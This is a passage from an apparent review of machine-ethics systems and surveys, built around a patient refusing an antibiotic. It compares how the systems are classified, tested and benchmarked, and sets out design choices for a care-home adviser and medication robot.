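| Deontic cognitive event calculus | double effect | none in particular | judges | quantified modal logic | undecidable | yes, from the patient's beliefs: accept in A, try again in B, unless its test for harmful means misfires |
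| FULL | Kant's universal law | none in particular | judges | quantified modal logic | undecidable | not from the maxim, which is the same in both |
| ETHAN | ranked concerns | aircraft emergencies | selects plans | yes-or-no labels | verified by model checking | if the labels differ and autonomy ranks first: accept in A, try again in B |
| Arkin's governor | prohibitions, obligations, limits on damage | lethal force | vetoes | true-or-false statements | rule checking | does not apply |
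| Clinical governor | prohibitions and obligations | talks between Parkinson's patients and carers | selects remarks | true-or-false statements | rule checking | no; same response to both |
| Consequence engines | predicted danger | physical harm in a laboratory | select actions | simulated positions | simulation and scoring | no; the 2014 engine tries again in both |
| Abel and colleagues' learner | consequences, with unknown rewards | none in particular | selects actions | states, probabilities, rewards | intractable to do exactly | by asking the patient, if the rewards are right: accept in A, try again in B |
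| Dargasz's robot | ranked reasons | none in particular | selects actions | default rules, neural networks | logical as far as the duty, learned after that | if someone reports the fear: accept in A, try again in B |
| Delphi | crowd judgements | everyday life | judges | text | prediction | it can read the difference; only tests show its answer |
| General-purpose language models | human preferences, sometimes written principles | anything a user describes | mostly advise | text | prediction | as Delphi |

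Eight of these systems can give the right advice about both patients, but only if someone supplies the patient's reason for refusing, as a score, a label, a belief or an answer to a question. A "yes" in the last column is therefore a weak reason to choose a system. Better reasoning would not help the consequence engines or SIROCCO, because they cannot represent the patient's fear.

### What a designer gives up

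A more expressive language makes it harder to guarantee an answer. A model checker can go through every combination of ETHAN's labels, whereas the search for a proof in the deontic cognitive event calculus may never finish. Zhong and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a logic that Bringsjord and Taylor designed in 2012 to control robots in war through divine commands. The program for this logic can check a proof that someone gives it but cannot find one, so it could not determine whether a robot may destroy a building.

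The refusal case needs only one true-or-false fact, whether the refusal is autonomous. But a richer language still helps, because the program can then ask the nurse an easier question, such as whether the patient believes the drug is poison. She can find that out by talking to him, whereas to answer "Is his refusal autonomous?" she would have to make most of the moral judgement herself.

More general systems are harder to test. The dilemma that Anderson, Anderson and Armen chose for MedEthEx has only 18 possible cases, so an ethicist could check the program's advice on all of them. Nobody can do that for HERA, which accepts any model someone writes, or for a language model. Testers have to examine such systems one domain at a time, using cases from people who know the domain. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider collecting these cases, with answers that experts accept, just as important as building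 the machines. They also think the philosophical difficulty of judging a machine's answers matters less if builders keep the machine to everyday situations, where people mostly agree.

Exact reasoning needs exact input, which people usually have to write. Zhong and colleagues observe that logic-based systems do well in well-defined settings, but that someone has to encode everything relevant by hand. They think this is why some papers only describe a system or build part of it. Programs that calculate with utilities are easier to get running, though someone still has to choose the numbers. The consequence engines avoid some of this work by using sensors, which can measure position and direction but not whether a fear is irrational. Language models accept a description in the nurse's own words, but without the guarantee that exact reasoning provides.

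Finally, the more a system acts on its own, the stronger the assurance it needs. Suppose a program is wrong about 5 patients in 100, and nurses notice four out of five of its errors. If the program only advises the nurses, they will be misled about one patient in 100. If a robot acts on the same verdicts, it will treat all five patients wrongly. This difference shrinks if nurses come to trust the program and stop checking its advice.

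There are intermediate steps between advising and acting. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a program can summarise the available information, interpret it, list the possible actions or suggest one. They think people will accept decision support more readily than machines that decide alone. Nallur doubts that keeping a human in every decision is always practical, because waiting for one after a large accident could slow rescue and treatment. That is a reason to let some machines act alone, but their builders should still provide just as much evidence.

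### Three frameworks for classifying the field

Tolmeijer and colleagues sort a system's features into three groups. The first contains only the system's type of ethical theory. The non-technical group covers whether the builders wrote the standard down or trained it into the system, whether the design allows for different moral outlooks, what the system contributes, how its builders evaluated it and whether it has a specific domain. The technical group covers the programming technique, the form of the input, how much of the implementation is public, and practical features such as explanations and a user interface.

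Nallur compares ten implementations on seven axes. Two record whether the builders evaluated the system with users or in simulation. Two describe how the system represents actions and ethics. The other three record whether it considers one agent or several, whether it continues to learn, and whether other people can download it.

Zhong and colleagues use categories that follow the steps of a decision. "Source" is what guides the system, such as rules, consequences, virtues or examples. "Decision" is how the system reaches an answer, which may be top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. "Evaluation" covers the criteria for judging the system and the techniques for applying them.

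| Dimension | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Nallur | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical theory | covered | no separate axis; partly visible under representation of ethics | covered, with datasets as a further source |
| Domain | covered | not an axis; a separate table sorts techniques by kind of machine | partly: general or domain-specific rules |
| Role | partly: judging is separate, but advice, vetoes and execution share a category | omitted | omitted |
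| Knowledge representation | partly: form of input and some techniques | covered by two axes | partly: logic or utilities |
| Reasoning | technique and any proofs, but not soundness or completeness | no separate axis | technique and computing cost, but not soundness or completeness |

The omission of role is the most serious for the hospital's designer, because a system's role determines how much assurance she needs. Tolmeijer and colleagues place MedEthEx, Arkin's governor and the 2014 consequence engine together under "action selection/execution", although MedEthEx advises a nurse, the governor stops weapons and the engine moves a robot. Zhong and colleagues list five questions behind their framework. The first is how much autonomy machines should have, but they set it aside as beyond the survey's scope.

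A missing column can also make a system look worse than it is. In Nallur's table, three of the ten implementations have user studies and five have simulations. ETHAN has neither, so it looks unchecked in the evaluation columns, although it is one of the most thoroughly verified programs in the field. Its model checking appears only in the description of how it represents ethics.

### The field in 2020

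Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases and followed up related work until they found no more papers that met their criteria. The 48 machines they found are therefore the best available sample of early machine ethics, but the newest date from 2018, before people began to ask general-purpose language models for moral advice.

| Feature | Share in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Uses one type of ethical theory | about half |
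| Combines types of theory | about a quarter |
| Uses virtue ethics alone | none |
| Has no particular domain | almost three in four |
| Has no evaluation, or only an informal one | over half |
| Explains its output | nearly 35% |
| Processes its input automatically | 27% |
| Has a user interface | about one in five |
| Lets the user give feedback | under 17% |

Tolmeijer and her co-authors' table of theories lists 15 duty-based systems, nine consequentialist ones and only two particularist ones. Virtues appear only in combination with other theories. Howard and Muntean, for example, combined them with particularism, using neural networks improved by simulated evolution. About half of the hybrid systems ranked one theory above the others, usually duties above consequences. Researchers had been calling for hybrids since 2005, but Tolmeijer's team found no sign that they were becoming more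 common.

In an informal evaluation, authors worked through a few example scenarios or stated that the results looked reasonable. This may be enough for a paper about how to express a theory in logic, but not for a program that will advise nurses. Roughly half the designs allowed for more than one moral outlook, but in almost all of them users could not influence the finished system's output. Authors also seldom published their code, so a hospital in 2020 would have found very few programs it could install.

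### What had changed by 2025

Zhong and colleagues cover a selection of papers, so their counts are only a rough guide, but the selection includes new kinds of work.

Seven of the surveyed papers draw on virtue ethics, most of them from 2019 or later. Svegliato and colleagues (2021) have a machine choose actions that match the past actions of a moral exemplar, a person with expertise in the domain. Govindarajulu and colleagues (2019) formalise a theory in which one identifies exemplars by the admiration they arouse and then studies their traits. Bench-Capon (2020) treats virtues as preferences between values, so an agent can be described as selfish, altruistic or self-sacrificing. Thornton and colleagues (2017) give cars a "character" based on their role, which lets an ambulance with a dying patient run a red light.

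These designs have little in common apart from the name. The ambulance's exemption could just as well be an exception to a traffic rule. Copying an exemplar's behaviour also leaves out her reasons, which matter in virtue ethics.

Large collections of text are the other major change. Scruples contains 32,000 real-life situations, and Moral Stories contains 12,000 short stories by crowdworkers. ETHICS has scenarios for five perspectives (justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and commonsense morality) and excludes scenarios on which workers disagreed. Most of these data come from English speakers. One exception is EtiCor, which takes social norms for five regions from sources such as websites, magazines and tour guides' pamphlets. These collections let researchers train and test models on far more than MedEthEx's four cases, but few of them record what professionals think about problems such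 as a patient refusing an antibiotic.

The method a paper uses usually varies with its type of source. In the 2025 survey, about 70 per cent of the papers that use rules or consequences work top-down, and about 80 per cent of those that use datasets or examples work bottom-up. Virtue-based papers are evenly divided. Nearly half the top-down papers have no evaluation, while most bottom-up papers have one, partly because a labelled dataset includes answers to test against, whereas someone who writes a logical theory has to find them. The learned systems are therefore better tested, but most of the tests compare their answers with people's opinions.

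### Logic or habit?

Duties seem to suit rules, and consequences seem to suit optimisation, which means choosing the action with the best value under a fixed formula. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' tables, 12 of the 15 duty-based systems use some form of logic, compared with two of the nine consequentialist ones. Five of the consequentialist systems use optimisation, but so do five of the duty-based ones.

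The exceptions show that other pairings work. W.D. and the eldercare system EthEl apply duties by optimisation. Conversely, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the consequence engine as a rule-based program in 2015. They used rules so that a model checker could verify the program, not because of the ethical theory.

There is some technical basis for linking duties with logic. The Andersons found that a few logical clauses could reproduce ethicists' verdicts about refused treatments, but no weighted sum could. The case for linking consequences with optimisation is weaker, because HERA can compare totals, as a utilitarian must, inside a logical formula.

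Olson reports a more philosophical argument that machine ethics must be top-down, because a system that learns only from what people do would be inferring what ought to be from what is. The argument gives designers a reason to state a moral premise, but it does not favour duties over consequences, since the premise could be "maximise well-being" as easily as "keep promises". It also allows for learning, because a program can follow the stated premise that nurses should act as experienced ethicists advise, then learn from examples what the ethicists advise.

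Tolmeijer and colleagues identified three combinations that nobody had tried:

- pure consequentialism built partly top-down and partly bottom-up;
- optimisation built bottom-up;
- duties instilled by learning alone.

The gap for bottom-up optimisation is largely due to the survey's definition of optimisation as using a predetermined formula. A system that learned its formula would normally count as a learning system instead.

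The other two gaps look more like habit, because later work comes close to filling them. According to Zhong and colleagues, people list the actions and consequences for Krening's reinforcement learner (2023) and assign their values, and the machine learns which sequences of actions produce the highest total. Zhong and colleagues class it as bottom-up, but hybrid consequentialism seems an equally fair description. They also describe a conversational agent by Roselló-Marín and colleagues (2022) that has to survey people while they play a game. To make it show respect, its builders penalize it for asking a question while the player is absorbed.

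That agent also qualifies the claim in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* that rewards naturally suit consequentialism, because builders can attach a penalty to a kind of act, such as interrupting, as well as to an outcome. The agent still weighs the penalty against its other rewards, so it has learned a duty that a large enough reward could override. An absolute duty would need an additional mechanism, such as the shield in Dargasz's robot.

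Habit is also a likely explanation, given how the field is organised. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe separate clusters of researchers who confirm each other's assumptions and communicate little with other clusters, and Zhong and colleagues still found such clusters in 2025. Researchers who meet mostly logicians will tend to use logic, whatever ethical theory they want to encode.

### An adviser and a robot for a care home

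Suppose the designer's next client is a care home. It wants a program to advise nurses when residents refuse medicine.

The program gives advice, so it can leave disputed cases to the nurse. The domain is narrow and similar refusals recur, so the designer can collect cases on which ethicists and experienced nurses agree. These conditions favour duties and a learned rule. The designer should start with MedEthEx's three duties but use GenEth to build the rule, because it lets ethicists add features such as pressure from relatives.

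Anderson and Anderson designed GenEth's rules to cover more than their training cases, so the designer should check what a rule implies in other cases. With four features on the five-point scale, two actions can differ in 9<sup>4</sup> = 6,561 ways. A computer can quickly apply the rule to each of these in both directions and list every case where the rule ranks each action above the other or ranks neither above the other. The ethicists can settle the most likely of these cases, and the program can answer "undetermined" in the rest.

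A language model could propose the facts from the nurse's notes for her to confirm, as in the hybrid system described earlier. If she isn't sure whether a resident's fear is irrational, the program should show her how the advice depends on the answer.

The home also wants a robot that brings residents their medicine and reminds them to take it. Nobody will be there to reject a bad decision, so the designer should let the robot make as few decisions as possible. It needs only four actions: remind the resident, notify a nurse, call for emergency help, or leave the resident alone.

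According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, an overseer tells the robot EthEl when the resident should take the medicine, how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to reach its maximum. Suppose the harm from missing one drug grows steadily to a maximum of 2 over four hours. If the home wants a nurse to know by the time the harm reaches 1, EthEl must notify her after two hours.

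A nurse, rather than the robot, should judge whether a refusal is autonomous and record the result. In variant A, she has recorded an autonomous refusal of this drug, so the robot stops reminding the resident. In variant B, there is no such record, so the robot reminds him again and, if he still hasn't taken the drug after two hours, notifies the nurse, who can talk to him about his fear. If nobody has assessed a refusal yet, the robot treats it like B, so a resident like the one in A would at worst get a few unwanted reminders and a visit from a nurse.

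A strict ranking is enough for these decisions. Emergencies come first, then recorded refusals, then preventing harm from a missed dose. The robot's choice depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether the resident has fallen, whether he has taken the drug, whether an autonomous refusal is on record and whether the two hours are over. These have only 16 combinations, so a model checker can follow every order in which they might change. The designer should have it verify that the robot:

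- always calls for emergency help when it believes the resident has fallen;
- never reminds him after a nurse has recorded an autonomous refusal;
- always notifies a nurse when the two hours are over, if he has not taken the drug and no such refusal is on record.

A robot that never did anything would satisfy the property about reminders, so the two properties that require action are essential. The home also needs trials with the real robot in real rooms, because the proof would not show that the robot can recognise a fall.

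Other eldercare designs fit this job less well. According to Zhong and colleagues, the home robot of Van Dang and colleagues (2017) scores each action from −5 to 5 on each of Asimov's laws and adds the scores. If a resident ordered a meal that was bad for him, the robot might serve it because −3 for harm and +5 for obedience add up to +2. Zhong and colleagues also describe a robot by Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) that can temporarily bend its rules when earlier cases and expert knowledge support doing so. This would help where the rules overlook something, but every new case could change the robot's behaviour and require it to be checked again. In a care home with staff on duty, the robot can notify a nurse, who can make the exception herself. At night she may not answer, so the home must decide beforehand how long the robot should keep trying and whom it should call next.

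## How far the classifications and tests can be trusted

A count such as "15 duty-based systems" depends on someone reading each paper and choosing a label for it. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe more checks on their labels than the other two surveys do. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each system's ethical theory, and two computer scientists classified its technical features. They discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They do not report how often they agreed before the discussion, which would best show how clear the categories are.

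They also sent a draft to 45 authors whose systems they had classified. Of the 18 who replied, six agreed with the classification and 12 proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor. The team then changed six features of four papers. Each system has about 16 features, so if each reply covered one system, the changes affected 6 of 288 entries, or about 2 per cent. The true error rate may be higher, because 27 authors did not reply and those who did may not have checked every entry. Authors also know whether they published their code, but the ethical theory they name may differ from the one their code applies.

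Tolmeijer and colleagues write that they gave the label "ambiguous" to four papers on which the assessors could not agree, but their table lists eight. The other four probably fall under a wider definition of the label, which also covers papers with too little detail and papers whose standard comes from outside moral philosophy. Readers cannot tell which reason applies to which paper, so the table does not show how often the three assessors failed to agree.

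A single disputed label can change a finding about a rare category, but it would hardly affect a larger one, such as the 15 duty-based papers. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no system that uses virtue ethics alone, but they acknowledge that some people see virtue ethics in a 2008 program by Atkinson and Bench-Capon. They count this program as consequentialist because it checks whether an action's consequences promote a value, though their appendix describes it under the heading "ambiguous". If they had classified it under virtue ethics instead, they would have reported one such system.

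### The same systems in three surveys

The surveys also give different entries for the same systems:

| System and feature | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Nallur | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov robot: theory | consequences | consequences, with a "rule-based" technique | general rules |
| Thornton's car controller: theory | configurable | – | traffic laws and virtues |
| HERA: evaluation | none | user studies and simulations | – |
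| Clinical governor: theory | duties | no particular theory | – |

These are disagreements only if the surveys describe the same publications, and the details they give suggest that they do. Vanderelst and Winfield have two papers on ethical robots dated 2018, but all three surveys describe the one with Asimov's laws. In both accounts of Thornton's controller, it treats an ambulance's traffic violations more leniently. The two accounts of HERA fit the same 2017 article, and the two of the clinical governor describe the same rules for patients and carers.

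The surveys agree that the Asimov robot takes its laws from Asimov and chooses by scores, although their classifications appear to conflict. Zhong and colleagues classify systems both by where their guidance comes from and by how they decide. They put the robot under general rules in the first classification, because its guidance is Asimov's three laws, and among systems that calculate utilities in the second.

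Thornton's controller is harder to classify. Zhong and colleagues can list it twice because their categories overlap, but Tolmeijer's team had to choose one label. They chose "configurable", which they define as leaving the choice of theory to whoever installs the system. "Hybrid" would fit their definitions better, because their own summary describes a controller that combines duties, consequences and virtues, using each for a different purpose.

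The entries for HERA differ partly because "evaluation" can mean different things. The studies with the robot IMMANUEL examined how people reacted to it, not whether its verdicts were right, so some readers might count them as evaluation and others might not. Still, the entry "none" seems too harsh, because the HERA article works through several example cases, and Tolmeijer and colleagues accept example cases as an informal evaluation of the Paris program.

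Nallur classifies the clinical governor inconsistently, saying in his table that it implements no particular theory and in his text that it uses deontological ethics. Each description is partly justified, because the governor's obligations and prohibitions have the structure of duties, but its builders took them from medical sources and not from a moral philosopher.

Zhong and colleagues admit that classifying systems is somewhat subjective, and give the line between bottom-up and hybrid systems as an example. A designer can still use the labels to find systems worth reading about, but should not choose one system over another based on their labels, especially if the labels come from different surveys.

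### Three theories in one small world

Unlike the surveys, *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) applies three types of ethical theory to the same situation, taken from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent either works, which produces a surplus of food, or plays. In winter, an agent that played has nothing to eat and must ask a worker for food. The worker can give its surplus away or feast on it, and if it feasts, the other agent dies. The two moral questions are whether to work in summer and whether to feed an idler in winter.

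A diagram represents this world as states connected by actions. Each action has a label showing whether it promotes or reduces life or pleasure, and for whom. Bench-Capon considers how designers with different theories would build an agent for this world.

The consequentialist agent searches ahead through the diagram and picks the action with the best results. If only pleasure counted, the agent would play, but everyone dies if everyone plays. To justify putting life first, Bench-Capon adds a ranking of human needs based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's, in which food is more basic than company and company more basic than personal fulfilment, so the agent should work. In winter the idler's need for food outweighs the worker's wish to feast, but feeding idlers every year would encourage idleness. The agent might therefore feed an idler the first time and refuse after that.

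The duty-based designer deletes the forbidden actions from the diagram. If she deletes playing in summer and giving food to idlers in winter, the agent has to work in summer and refuse idlers in winter. This is easy to program, but the agent cannot break a rule even when it should. To allow exceptions, such as an agreed year off, she would have to add more detail to the states.

For virtue ethics, Bench-Capon has the agent collect arguments for and against each action and weigh them by its preferences. These preferences must avoid vices such as selfishness, which means putting one's own less basic need above somebody else's more basic one. The agent works because playing would be imprudent, irresponsible or selfish. In winter, Bench-Capon lets the agent either refuse an idler food, which is just, or forgive a first offence and give it, which is tolerant. If the agent and the idler had agreed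 to take turns, giving the food would be keeping a promise.

All three designs recommend work, and all allow an idler to go hungry eventually. They differ when something happens that the diagram leaves out. Suppose the grasshopper has a gun. The consequentialist ant doesn't foresee being shot, so it refuses to hand over the food and dies, which makes its choice wrong by its own theory. The duty-based ant also refuses and dies, but its choice was right by its theory because it followed the rules. The virtue-based ant can give up the food if the grasshopper presents a new argument, that it will die if it refuses.

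Bench-Capon concludes that duties suit small, predictable systems, consequences suit larger ones that are still well defined, and virtues suit situations the designer cannot fully foresee. He adds that an agent with explicit preferences can offer better excuses when things go wrong, because people discuss one another's conduct in similar terms.

Bench-Capon's comparison rests on argument rather than experiment, and it changes the reasoning technique along with the ethical theory. Each theory is paired with its own technique, which is deleting actions, searching, or weighing arguments. The virtue-based ant survives because it can accept information from others, which has little to do with virtue. A consequentialist ant that could add the gun to its diagram would hand over the food too. Bench-Capon describes his virtue-based method as somewhat like consequentialism with the preferences made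 explicit. That similarity also helps explain why people disagree about the 2008 program. His results are good reasons to let an agent accept information from others in unpredictable surroundings, but weaker reasons to prefer one ethical theory.

### Changing one thing at a time

A table of unlike systems has the same weakness on a larger scale. MedEthEx and the 2014 consequence engine give different advice about the patient in variant A, who has thought his refusal through. They also differ in theory, domain, role, representation and reasoning, so any of these five could explain the different advice. The Paris group's comparison of experimental treatments changed only the standard of the right between rows, so that change must have caused the different verdicts.

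Changing one dimension from a single starting point can also mislead, as the illustrative HERA models of the refusal case show. In the second row below, trying again puts slight pressure on the patient in A, and this pressure is the means to his cure.

| Model | Utilitarian verdict | Double effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out why he refuses | try again in A and B | permits trying again in A and B |
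| Includes why he refuses | try again in A and B | permits trying again only in B |

If a designer starts at the top left and changes only the theory or only the representation, the nurse may still try again with both patients. If she changes both, the verdicts for the two patients differ. Changing one at a time could therefore lead her to conclude wrongly that neither matters, so she needs to try each theory with each representation.

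Two systems cannot always share a representation. A list of scores for outcomes cannot express an intention, for example, so nobody can use it to test the doctrine of double effect. But when two systems can share a representation, comparing them with it held fixed shows much more about their theories than comparing their rows in a survey.

### What counts as the right answer?

A controlled comparison can show why two systems disagree, but testers need a standard to judge which of them is right. According to Nallur, the most popular standard in machine ethics is a set of dilemmas. He lists the trolley problem, the burning room, the choice between baking a cake and killing someone, and the robot that lies to get a patient to exercise. He cites a 2018 paper by Bjørgen and colleagues on dilemmas as benchmarks, and notes that engineers see dilemmas as a neutral and objective test.

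Dilemmas are more useful for showing which moral principle a program applies than for grading its answers. Philosophers designed the trolley cases to bring out differences between principles, so a program that permits pulling the switch but not pushing the man is probably not a simple utilitarian. Philosophers disagree about whether that answer is right. When builders choose both the dilemma and the expected answer, a pass shows only that the program does what they wanted. The burning room dilemma instead tests how a robot acts when it doesn't know what its owner values.

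Nallur mentions the objections that these dilemmas cover few domains and may reflect the biases of the technologists who use them. Adding more dilemmas would help with the narrow coverage. He finds the broader objection, that dilemmas are unsuitable as tests, harder to reconcile with engineers' need for benchmarks. He expects engineers to keep using dilemmas until somebody proposes an alternative.

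Public opinion is one alternative, and it is easy to collect in bulk. Zhong and colleagues describe the Moral Machine, a website that gathered over 40 million decisions about unavoidable accidents with self-driving cars. But even with that many answers, researchers still have to decide whose answers should count and how to combine them when people disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that opinions vary between cultures, that nations are split over questions such as abortion, and that many people once considered slavery acceptable.

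Experts might avoid the worst mistakes of a majority, but they also disagree with each other, as they did about refused treatments in GenEth's test. Some researchers also question whether moral expertise exists.

The law is a definite standard where it applies, as it does to targets in war, but it doesn't cover most everyday morality. Lying is usually legal, for example, but a care robot shouldn't lie all the time. Breaking the law is also sometimes right, which is why ETHAN may violate the rules of the air to save lives. Tolmeijer and colleagues list the Asimov robot among systems tested against laws, but they presumably mean Asimov's laws, which have no legal force.

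Formal proof shows only that a system follows its specification. Tolmeijer and colleagues therefore also want evidence of external validity, meaning that the system behaves as expected in different cases.

### Do moral benchmarks have a ground truth?

Engineers call the correct answers in a test set its ground truth. The doubts about each standard suggest a general argument that moral benchmarks have none. Tolmeijer and colleagues raise most of its points, though they don't set them out in this form:

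1. A benchmark score shows how often a system judges correctly only if the benchmark's own answers are correct.
2. A moral answer is correct only if something makes it correct, such as an objective moral fact.
3. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any such facts.
4. Even if there are, nobody has a reliable way to establish them, because the public, experts and lawmakers disagree and have sometimes agreed on something wrong.
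5. Nobody can therefore know that a benchmark's answers are correct, and a high score shows only agreement with the people who wrote them.

The first premise is hard to deny. The third is true but supports the argument less than it seems to, because people can know that cruelty is wrong without knowing what ultimately makes it wrong, just as they could count long before anyone had a theory of numbers.

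The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is too strong. Disagreement about abortion is no reason to doubt that it is wrong for a nurse to mock her patients. The example of slavery proves that a consensus can be mistaken, but only because people now know that slavery was wrong, so it also supports the view that people can know some moral truths. The old consensus also left out the enslaved people, which is a reason to ask those affected by a machine before trusting an agreed answer.

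Tolmeijer and colleagues respond to the worry similarly, advising builders to limit machines to everyday settings, where testers can find cases whose answers hardly anyone disputes.

This reply justifies using moral benchmarks for one purpose, identifying bad systems. A system that fails uncontroversial cases is bad, whatever the ultimate truth about morality. Passing them is weaker evidence, because many systems may pass and still differ on all the difficult cases. If ethicists agree about 80 of the 100 refusals a hospital sees in a year, and a program gets 76 of these right, it scores 95 per cent. But that score doesn't measure how it handles the other 20, which are probably the ones the nurses wanted advice about. The ETHICS dataset has this limit because it deliberately leaves out disputed scenarios.

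Testers can also make narrower claims. Zhong and colleagues separate normative evaluation, which checks a system against stated guidelines, from descriptive evaluation, which checks it against what people actually decide. A hospital could report that a program follows the hospital's policy on refusals in 95 per cent of cases. That claim would be true or false even if there were no objective moral facts, though somebody would still have to defend the policy.

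### The 5E proposal

Benchmarks let testers choose the questions. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, starts from the other side, with people who want to object to what a machine has decided. Her "5E" framework gives them five grounds:

- Ethical: the decision violates a moral theory or an accepted standard.
- Epistemological: the system had false, missing or irrelevant facts, or learned from biased data.
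- Explainable: the system cannot give adequate reasons.
- Empirical: the facts were right, but the system still failed in practice.
- Evaluative: people cannot give feedback, intervene or override it.

Aijaz considers the last ground the most important. An objector also records the stage of the product's life, from first concept to redesign, and whether the harm reaches an individual, the people close to them, society or the whole world.

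This is useful as a checklist. Suppose the patient in variant A complains that a program told the nurse to keep pressing him. If nobody recorded the doctor's explanation of the risks, the ground for his complaint is epistemological, and the hospital should fix its records. If the record was complete but the program ranks health above any refusal, the ground is ethical. If the nurse had no way to ignore the advice, the ground is evaluative. A benchmark score would not distinguish these faults or give the patient a say.

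The framework is much weaker as a measurement. Objectors assign numbers for the stage, the grounds and the reach of the harm, based on their own understanding of the context. Aijaz deliberately sets no fixed scale, so two patients with the same complaint could give the same program very different scores. She writes the result as the intersection of the three sets of numbers, P ∩ E ∩ S, but presumably means that an objection should mention all three. A literal intersection would contain only what the sets share, and a production stage has nothing in common with a type of harm.

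The ethical ground is also too easy to satisfy. An objector may appeal to any valid moral theory, and because theories conflict, somebody could contest almost any choice in a trolley case. The framework is therefore useful for starting a discussion, but an objection that meets its criteria is weak evidence that a system is at fault. The ground about explanations rests on the assumption that these machines are black boxes, which is true of language models but not of MedEthEx, HERA or ETHAN.

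Aijaz also acknowledges that people usually object only after a product is in use, that a complaint tends to get attention once the problem affects a whole community, and that in medicine or war there may be no time to object. Her framework could therefore supplement testing before release but not replace it.

### What a fair common test would hold fixed

Suppose the hospital wants to compare MedEthEx, a HERA model and a language model on 100 refusals. It should give all three the same patients, the same two options and the same question. A program that picks the better action and one that identifies the permissible actions can both be right about a patient and still give different answers.

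The test must also control how much help each system gets. If an ethicist enters "the refusal is autonomous" for HERA while the language model reads a nurse's untidy notes, the test partly compares the ethicist with the language model. The hospital could run the test twice. In the first round, ordinary nurses would enter the cases into each system from the same notes, with the same time limit. In the second, every system would receive the same agreed facts. A system that does well only in the second round reasons well but depends on expert input, which a ward may not have at night.

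People who did not train or build the systems should write the answers. The cases should be new, unlike many in GenEth's test, because a language model's training data may include published cases. The set should include pairs like variants A and B, where one relevant fact changes, to catch a system that always gives the same advice. It should also include pairs where only the wording changes, to catch a system that responds to irrelevant details.

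Testers also have to decide beforehand how to treat a missing answer. Suppose one program answers 60 of the 100 cases and gets 57 right, while another answers all of them and gets 85 right. The first is right 95 per cent of the time when it answers and makes three errors, but it leaves 40 patients to the nurse. The second makes 15 errors. The first may well be the better adviser. But a robot that has to act would take its default action whenever an answer was missing, so the testers should score that action too.

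Even a test like this would cover only systems that can do the same job, which rules out Arkin's governor. A score for advice about refusals also would not show how well any of the three would drive a car.
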